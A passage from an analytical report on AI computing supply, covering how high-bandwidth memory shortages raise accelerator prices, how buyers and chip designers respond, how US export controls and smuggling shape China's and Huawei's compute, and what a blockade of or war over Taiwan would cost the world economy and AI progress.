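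Some industry estimates suggest that HBM contract prices could double in 2027, according to Narahari. At Nvidia's gross margin of 75 percent, an accelerator that sells for $40,000, for example, costs $10,000 to make. If HBM accounts for 63 percent of that, or $6,300, a doubling would raise the production cost to $16,300. The price to the buyer would then depend on the margin Nvidia sets.

| Nvidia's decision | New price | Increase | Gross margin |
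|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the price unchanged | $40,000 | none | 59% |
| Add only the extra cost | $46,300 | 16% | 65% |
| Keep the margin at 75 percent | $65,200 | 63% | 75% |

In general, if m is the gross margin, h is HBM's share of production cost and x is the proportional rise in the price of HBM, then

increase in price = (1 − m)·h·x when Nvidia adds only the extra cost

increase in price = h·x when it keeps the same margin.

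The example is rough because the margin covers all of Nvidia's products and the 63 percent covers four companies' chips. But the four companies' component costs in 2025 were about 27 percent of worldwide spending on AI chips, close to the 25 percent assumed here.

The 16 percent increase is similar to the one Nvidia's customers expect in 2027. This suggests that Nvidia is not trying to keep its margin on the extra memory. It doesn't show that Nvidia is passing on a doubling of HBM prices, because servers also contain a lot of ordinary DRAM, whose price has risen much more. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar grew 49 percent a year through 2025. At that rate, a 16 percent price increase is equivalent to losing four or five months of progress, and a 63 percent increase would be equivalent to losing about 15 months. Both are small compared with the roughly ten years that ordinary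 DRAM prices had fallen behind their recent trend, because HBM is a small part of what an Nvidia customer pays.

Companies that design their own chips have less protection. Google and Amazon pay their manufacturing partners much less than Nvidia charges for comparable chips, so HBM is a larger part of their bill. A company that paid exactly the production cost would pay the full 63 percent increase. In-house chips also need memory from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, so designing them doesn't avoid the shortage.

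### More work from each unit of computing

Raw computing power is a poor measure of how much AI work chips can do, especially when memory is scarce. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) divides the work of responding to a user into two stages. The chip first processes the user's whole input at once, which mostly requires calculation. It then generates the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, it must read the model's parameters and stored results from the conversation so far from high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

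Kimi K2.6, an open model, has about a trillion parameters, which take up 500 gigabytes. The HBM in a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 GPUs can deliver 576 terabytes a second, so reading the parameters takes about 0.9 milliseconds. The rack can use a single read to produce one token for each of hundreds of users, but it must also read each user's stored conversation. These reads take less time with faster memory but not with faster arithmetic.

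*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) therefore introduced an index that includes memory and communication between chips as well as calculations per second. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li), Epoch AI combined this index with data on chip sales and found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity, measured in 8-bit operations, grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of raw computing could support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier, largely because newer chips are better suited to it.

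The 4.6-fold figure depends on the method. In May 2026, Epoch AI had estimated that capacity to serve a fixed model was growing 3.4-fold a year. It based this on growth in computing power and memory bandwidth, using 111 test runs to adjust for the gap between theoretical and actual speeds. Both estimates describe what chips could do if companies installed and fully used them, not how much work they did.

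Demand may be growing even faster. The number of tokens that AI companies process has risen about tenfold a year, according to the same analysis. If demand grows tenfold a year and capacity 3.4-fold, demand would catch up in about 18 months even if capacity started out five times as large. There could have been a large surplus to begin with or a severe shortage, depending on what people were asking the models to do. Epoch AI estimated that the world's Blackwell GPUs could generate 20 billion tokens a second for short requests but only 500 million for the very long ones typical of some agents. Its estimates of demand ranged from 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second.

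### How buyers and designers have responded

The largest AI companies have secured computing with four- or five-year contracts, each often covering 50 or 100 megawatts, enough for roughly 24,000 or 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs. SemiAnalysis reports that some smaller companies have also begun to sign for more than four years and pay over 20 percent in advance. These contracts can eventually increase supply because they help cloud companies borrow money for new data centers, but in the short run they mostly determine who gets the existing GPUs. AI companies have also renewed contracts for old H100s, some at the same price as two or three years earlier, which keeps those chips off the market.

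Buyers have made similar agreements for memory, some with price ceilings. Customers have also reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix. This could add supply, because a memory maker takes less risk when a customer pays for the equipment, but it can't make construction much faster. Cloud companies may also buy some memory modules directly instead of through the rack's supplier. Morgan Stanley estimates that this would cut the price of a Rubin rack from $7.8 million to about $6.7 million, though part of that reduction may just be memory that the cloud companies pay for separately.

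Chip designs have adapted less. Nvidia had increased the amount of HBM on its GPUs for several generations, but a Rubin GPU carries 288 gigabytes, the same as a B300. Nvidia probably decided this before the shortage, since a new accelerator takes years to develop. The full Rubin system doesn't economize on memory either, because it has 2.6 times as much low-power DRAM as HBM. Using more low-power DRAM would be a good way to save HBM if ordinary DRAM were cheap, but its price has risen more than HBM's.

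Software can change faster than hardware. When an agent works on a long task, the stored results from its earlier steps can fill the HBM. SemiAnalysis describes programs that move these results to ordinary DRAM or an SSD and bring them back when needed. Kimi K2.6 instead stores them in compressed form. This roughly quadruples the work in part of the calculation but greatly reduces how much data the chip has to read, which is worthwhile when memory is the main limit.

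Another technique, speculative decoding, uses a small model to guess several tokens ahead. The large model then checks all the guesses in one pass, so the chip reads its parameters fewer times. Epoch AI estimates that this raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2. Since

cost per token = hourly rent / tokens per hour,

an improvement of that size would more than offset the 41 percent rise in H100 contract prices between October 2025 and April 2026. Most large providers probably used speculative decoding already, so they would need other improvements to offset the increase.

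Using a smaller or more efficient model can save even more. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) treats HBM as the bottleneck and calculates how many accelerators the industry could make with the HBM expected to ship from 2025 through 2027. Running the most capable models, those accelerators could supply as many working hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. Running DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, they could match 8 billion, at least 11 times as many. An hour of work from a cheaper model may be worth less, and data centers may not be ready for all of the chips. Still, the comparison shows that the amount of AI work a given supply of HBM can support depends on the model.

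The price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology, according to research summarized in *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026). Better models and software can therefore make AI cheaper to use even while chips become more expensive to rent.

### Who has gone without?

Companies without long-term contracts have had the most trouble getting accelerators. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s in early 2026, half of the providers it asked had sold out. New Blackwell clusters would not be available until June or July, and customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. Some companies with GPUs divided up their clusters and sublet them.

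The largest AI developers kept expanding their computing. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Its spending has grown about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. When prices rise, spending grows faster than the amount of computing it buys. If Anthropic had paid 40 percent more for the same computing, a fourfold increase in spending would have bought only 2.9 times as much. That would still exceed the growth in worldwide chip sales, and Anthropic's older contracts probably protected it from part of the price increase.

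Some of these companies' customers still got less than they wanted. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that Anthropic told subscribers they would reach their usage limits faster at busy times, and stopped some outside tools from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions. OpenAI began to close its video generator, Sora, while the number of developers using its coding assistant rose to four million a week. Both companies' decisions are consistent with a need to ration computing, though OpenAI may have had other reasons to close Sora. Scientific American attributes the pressure to demand growing faster than companies can build and power data centers, not specifically to memory.

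### Slower growth or more expensive growth?

Through mid-2026, there is strong evidence that the memory shortage made growth in AI computing more expensive, but only weak evidence that it slowed that growth. Contract rents rose sharply, but chip sales kept growing at a rate Epoch AI can't distinguish from the previous one. Buyers of phones and PCs bore much of the shortage instead.

Growth could still have been faster without the shortage. If HBM limits how many accelerators the industry can make, as Li and Bye assume, more HBM would have meant more accelerators. SemiAnalysis provides more direct evidence, reporting that cloud companies delayed or abandoned clusters because of server prices, though it gives no numbers. But power and data center construction were also limiting growth, so some additional chips might have gone unused. No published estimate separates the effects of these limits.

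The effect may become clearer in 2027, when the higher server prices begin to apply. If prices rose by 16 percent, a buyer with a fixed budget would get about 14 percent fewer systems. Because computing additions are growing 2.5-fold a year, this would delay them by only two months. If HBM prices doubled and Nvidia raised its prices by 63 percent to keep its margin, the delay would be about six months.

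Budgets have not been fixed so far, but they may be approaching a limit. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. As a group, the companies would then have to borrow, sell shares or use savings to pay for further growth. If memory spending in 2027 matches TrendForce's forecast, they would also have less left for everything else, including accelerators.

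## Chokepoints that may not reopen: export controls on China and dependence on Taiwan

Most earlier shortages ended because producers could repair their plants, build new ones or find other suppliers. US-led export controls deny Chinese companies some of the machines and parts they need to do the same. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI accelerators, will probably produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. A war over Taiwan would be a much larger shock, because it could stop most of the world's advanced chip production at once.

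### Controls on chips, tools and memory

A Chinese company can buy finished accelerators abroad or have them made at home from logic dies and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The United States and its allies restrict both, along with some of the machines that make the parts.

In October 2022, the US government restricted sales of accelerators to China based on their arithmetic performance and the speed of their links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which were about as fast as the A100 and H100 but had slower links. The government restricted those a year later, and Nvidia designed the H20, which had about 15 percent of the H200's arithmetic performance but high memory bandwidth.

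US policy has since changed direction several times. In April 2025 the government required licenses for the H20 as well, then relented in July. In December President Trump allowed sales of the much faster H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for certain chips with case-by-case review. According to Tom's Hardware, Chinese companies still had to wait several months to order, and only some institutions and uses qualified.

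The controls on tools matter most in lithography. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers, compared with 193 for the best older machines, so they can draw much finer lines in one exposure. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and export restrictions have kept them out of China since 2019, according to ChoZan's *China AI Chips*. SMIC, China's leading foundry, gets fine lines from older machines by exposing the same layer several times, which is slower and more expensive. Epoch AI reports that SMIC's densest mass-production process fits 113 million transistors on a square millimeter, about half as many as the TSMC process Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips.

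In December 2024 the US government also restricted sales of HBM to China. This affects Chinese chip designers even when they have plenty of logic dies. But the controls are not entirely consistent. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that the H200 contains HBM3E, which US companies may not export to China separately.

### How many accelerators Huawei can make

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 of its Ascend accelerators in 2025, while Nvidia sold 4.5 million chips. It expects 1.5 million from Huawei and 5.9 million from Nvidia in 2026. Epoch estimated Huawei's output mainly by working out where Huawei could get memory.

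| Huawei chip | Source of memory | Estimated units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably made in China | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Only about one in six of these chips uses Chinese HBM. Huawei seems to have designed the 950PR around the shortage. That chip mainly processes users' input, a task that needs relatively little memory bandwidth, and the company saves its scarce HBM for the 950DT.

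Researchers compare different chips by converting them to H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same peak arithmetic performance. By this measure, Huawei's 2026 output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million. Across Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges, Huawei's output is at most 6 percent of Nvidia's.

Logic dies have limited Huawei less than memory has. Despite the controls, it acquired more than 2.9 million dies made by TSMC, according to The Decoder. In September 2025 SemiAnalysis expected that stock to last no more than nine months, but thought SMIC would have enough capacity to replace those dies. Making millions of Ascend dies a month would take at most 20,000 wafers, and SMIC could process at least 45,000 a month on its advanced lines by the end of 2025.

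Chinese firms also bought more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before the December 2024 controls took effect, enough for one to two million Ascend chips. Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026. After that, production will depend on smuggling and on two Chinese memory makers, CXMT and the smaller XMC.

Epoch AI therefore also calculated what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. The gap with Nvidia is roughly the product of two ratios:

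compute gap = gap in usable HBM × gap in compute per gigabyte of HBM.

Nvidia's output would be about 200 times Huawei's in 2026 (73 × 2.7) and about 100 times Huawei's in 2028 (11 × 9). The first factor falls because CXMT's expansion eases Huawei's memory problem, and the second rises because Nvidia's chips keep improving while Huawei relies on SMIC's older processes. Huawei would still be far behind if it solved only its memory problem.

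Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese companies delivered 1.65 million AI chips in 2025, so Huawei made roughly half. Its rival Cambricon aimed to deliver 500,000 in 2026, more than three times its 2025 output, but Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* names low yields at SMIC and a lack of HBM as obstacles. Because Huawei's rivals use the same suppliers, some of their production may take capacity from Huawei instead of adding to China's total.

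### China's share of the world's AI computing

Chinese companies have far more computing power than Huawei's output suggests, because they also use foreign chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up four sources of that computing power.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
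| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The total is about 14 percent of the 20 million H100-equivalents that the leading designers had sold worldwide. A colleague at ChinaTalk instead estimated the total from the computing that Chinese models need and got nearly the same number. The match is reassuring, but the ranges are so wide that it may be luck.

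Without the rented chips, the total is 1.8 million, or 9 percent of the world's computing. This agrees well with customs data in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which show that about 10 percent of the AI computing added since 2022 ended up in China and 72 percent in the United States.

The gap is wider among the largest data centers. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates from satellite images of buildings and cooling equipment that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The largest in August 2024 had about 80,000, two years before Horinger reached that size. Epoch AI expects Horinger to grow to 141,000 by early 2028. If the capacity of the world's largest data center keeps doubling every seven months, Horinger will then have about 2 percent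 of it.

Horinger is probably not the largest site with Huawei chips. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes another data center in Inner Mongolia, possibly used by ByteDance, with an estimated 123,000 H100-equivalents. It reached that size in December 2025, only about ten months after the first data center anywhere had passed it. But its chips were probably Ascend 910Cs, and a teardown of that model found TSMC dies and Korean HBM. The site may therefore be better evidence of China's stockpiles than of what its factories can make.

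### How much the controls have slowed China

The controls have made computing more expensive for Chinese buyers. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for Huawei's Ascend 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar. If performance per dollar grows 49 percent a year, as it did worldwide through 2025, a buyer of the Huawei chip is about three years behind. But the two chips offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar, so the difference is much smaller for work limited mainly by memory bandwidth.

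Smuggled Nvidia chips also resell for up to 1.5 to 2 times what server makers charge, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). At the same rate of progress, that markup puts a buyer 1 to 1.7 years behind. Nvidia does not repair smuggled chips.

Software adds to the disadvantage. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips. According to TechNode (2026), it now plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in a new data center, but to run models rather than train them. The order equals half of Epoch AI's estimate for all 950DT production in 2026, and the schedule depends on how fast Huawei can make the chips.

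Smuggling has offset a large part of the controls' effect. Epoch AI's estimate is higher than ChinaTalk's, at 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025, or about a third of the computing power inside China. Epoch AI combined two methods. The first adds up the chips that indictments and news reports say were diverted from legitimate supply chains, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusts the total for false allegations and undetected cases. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China by their likely sales. The estimate has a wide range, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected.

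Trade statistics support the view that smuggling is widespread. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Two countries' figures for the same trade often differ, but rarely by this much.

Chipmaking tools have also continued to reach China. KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia* found that direct imports from the United States fell by more than 34 percent in 2025, to about $2 billion, but imports from Singapore rose to $5.7 billion and those from Malaysia more than doubled to $3.4 billion. Much of this trade is probably legal, since US toolmakers have factories in both countries and the controls cover only some machines. The trade helps explain how SMIC could expand without EUV.

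Renting chips abroad, the largest source of computing in ChinaTalk's estimate, was generally legal until a US rule took effect on November 19, 2026. The rule requires a license to supply advanced chips to data centers that provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). It also requires licenses for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many US-owned companies. Companies with sales already under way have 90 days to get a license (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). It is too early to see the rule's effect, but if it removed all rented computing, ChinaTalk's total would fall by more than a third.

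The evidence therefore suggests that export controls have had a large effect on how much computing Chinese companies have and what they pay for it. The effect on their AI models is less clear. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, judge that the G7 countries and their partners dominate in chips and cloud computing but are only level with China in AI models.

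### Will the controls strengthen Huawei in the long run?

Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, called the shift of Chinese developers to Huawei chips a "horrible outcome" for America, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. Nvidia wanted to sell more chips in China, but the argument doesn't depend on its motives. Nvidia's software became good partly because the best AI developers used it, found its faults and asked for improvements. If Chinese developers can't get Nvidia chips, they will help improve Huawei's software instead. Their purchases also give Huawei money to invest. Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*.

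The Council on Foreign Relations argues that Huawei can't catch up and that the controls should stay. It says the H200 is far better for training than any other chip available in China, so selling it would give Chinese developers something they can't make themselves. Epoch AI's projections support the claim that Huawei can't catch up. If China's total DRAM capacity reached 2 million wafers a month by the end of 2030, well above the 1.4 million in one forecast, and 30 percent went to HBM, Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year. That is less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028. Even if Huawei received ten times as much smuggled HBM as China could supply to it in 2028, its output that year would reach only 11 percent of Nvidia's.

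The main disagreement is over what Chinese companies would do if they could buy freely. If they would choose Nvidia, the controls are creating customers for Huawei. But after the US government allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, the Chinese government restricted imports of the chip. This suggests that it would protect Huawei's market even without US controls, which weakens Huang's argument.

The effect of the controls after 2030 is uncertain. Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese EUV machines before then. Huawei also plans to stack layers of logic, which would fit more transistors on a chip without finer lines, but the first Ascend chip made this way isn't due until 2030. If either approach works, the controls will have delayed China by several years. Otherwise China will keep falling further behind Nvidia, which would be a slowdown relative to the rest of the world.

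### How much depends on Taiwan and ASML

Taiwan has 62 percent of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic chips and 31 percent for less advanced ones, and TSMC earns 70 percent of the world's foundry revenue, according to a Bloomberg Economics report republished by Insurance Journal (2026). Other sources give Taiwan a larger share of the most advanced chips. Geopolitical Monitor, for example, puts it at about 90 percent. The estimates probably differ because the sources count different processes as advanced. The higher figure is the better guide for AI, because TSMC makes the logic dies for all the leading US accelerators. In January 2026, 94 percent of US GPU imports came from Taiwan, according to Chmura.

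TSMC's main packaging plants are also in Taiwan, so a new fab abroad would not be enough to replace Taiwan. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* describes a Taiwanese chip industry of more than 300 companies that cover design, masks, production, packaging and testing.

Replacing TSMC's plants would take at least several years. A single very large fab takes about three years to build in the United States, and TSMC has many. After a disaster, companies trying to build fabs would compete for the same machines and experienced engineers. Once built, a new fab takes time to reach good yields.

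Losing ASML would have a slower effect. Chip production would continue at first, because existing EUV machines could run for as long as their owners had spare parts and technicians, but nobody could add much advanced capacity. Judging roughly from China's experience, developing a replacement would take more than a decade. China has had a strong reason to develop its own EUV machines since 2019 and probably won't have them before 2030. A group of countries that still had ASML's suppliers and former employees could be faster.

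### Estimates of the cost of a blockade or war

Bloomberg Economics modeled a Chinese blockade of Taiwan and a war between the United States and China. The table shows its main assumptions and the change in GDP after one year.

| | Blockade | War |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed length | One year | One year |
| Output of phones and other advanced electronics | −60% | −75% outside China |
| Output of cars and other products with older chips | −30% | −65% outside China |
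| US–China trade | Tariffs of 50% | Stops completely |
| World GDP | −5.3% | −9.6% ($10.6 trillion) |
| US GDP | −3.2% | −6.6% |
| China's GDP | −8.9% | −11% |
| Taiwan's GDP | −12.5% | −40% (assumed) |

The model assumes that factories lose output in proportion to their lost chips. In the war scenario, China also stops exporting older chips, which removes another 32 percent of the world's capacity to make them. Damage to shipping and a fall in share prices add to the losses.

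Industries that use chips directly produce 5.3 percent of the world's output. Even if all of them lost 75 percent of their production, the direct loss would be 4 percent of world GDP. More than half of the estimated cost of a war must therefore come from other industries, trade and financial markets, where the assumptions are hardest to check.

Some of the estimate's assumptions make the losses too large. Bloomberg Economics thinks a war could plausibly last a few months and a blockade would end well before a year. Companies would also use scarce chips in their most valuable products, as carmakers did in 2021. But the estimate leaves out the loss of Chinese minerals and may understate a collapse in AI investment. If all production that depends on chips stopped, world GDP would fall by more than 15 percent.

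A 2022 study for the Semiconductor Industry Association estimated that a blockade could reduce US output by 11 percent and China's by 16 percent, according to a New York Times report cited by Finviz. The US figure is more than three times Bloomberg's, which suggests that these estimates are useful mainly as orders of magnitude.

The studies agree that China would lose more than the United States. Epoch AI also finds that China is 2.7 times as exposed to interruptions in chip supply. The prospect of greater losses could discourage China from attacking, but it wouldn't help anyone recover. RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* describes an exercise in which US officials and companies looked for responses to a loss of Taiwan's chips and generally found no good short-term options.

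### How far AI computing would fall behind

GDP estimates don't show what would happen to AI. A simple calculation gives some idea. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. Suppose a war removes a share L of production, output stays at the lower level for T years, and growth then resumes at the old rate. Sales of new computing power would end up behind their old path by

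lag = T − ln(1 − L)/ln(2.5) years.

| Share of production lost | Growth resumes at once | Growth resumes after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | 1.1 years | 4.1 years |
| 90% | 2.5 years | 5.5 years |

The time without growth matters as much as the size of the loss. Growth of 2.5-fold a year would make up for even a 90 percent loss in two and a half years, but much of that growth has come from TSMC's new processes and packaging lines. Without them, growth probably could not resume immediately. If it resumed at a lower rate, the trend would slow, not just be delayed.

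Chips already in data centers outside the war zone would keep working. AI companies could keep improving their software to get more from the same hardware, so progress in AI wouldn't necessarily stop. But chips would become much harder to get, and the price of renting them would probably rise far more than it did in early 2026, when sales of new chips were still growing quickly.

### Why earlier recoveries are a poor guide

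After the Thai floods and the loss of Ukrainian neon, most of the industry was undamaged and could help replace what was lost. A war over Taiwan would remove most of the advanced fabs, many of the people who know how to run them, and the packaging lines. It would also disrupt shipping from South Korea, where Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the world's HBM, so several chokepoints would close at the same time.

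Past price data can't measure this risk either, because Farmer and Lafond's data include no event that destroyed the leading producer of a technology. The long peace in the Taiwan Strait also doesn't prove that the risk is small. Even if the chance of war were 7 percent every year, there would be about a 5 percent chance of 40 years without one. Bloomberg Economics considers a war unlikely for now but thinks the risk is rising.
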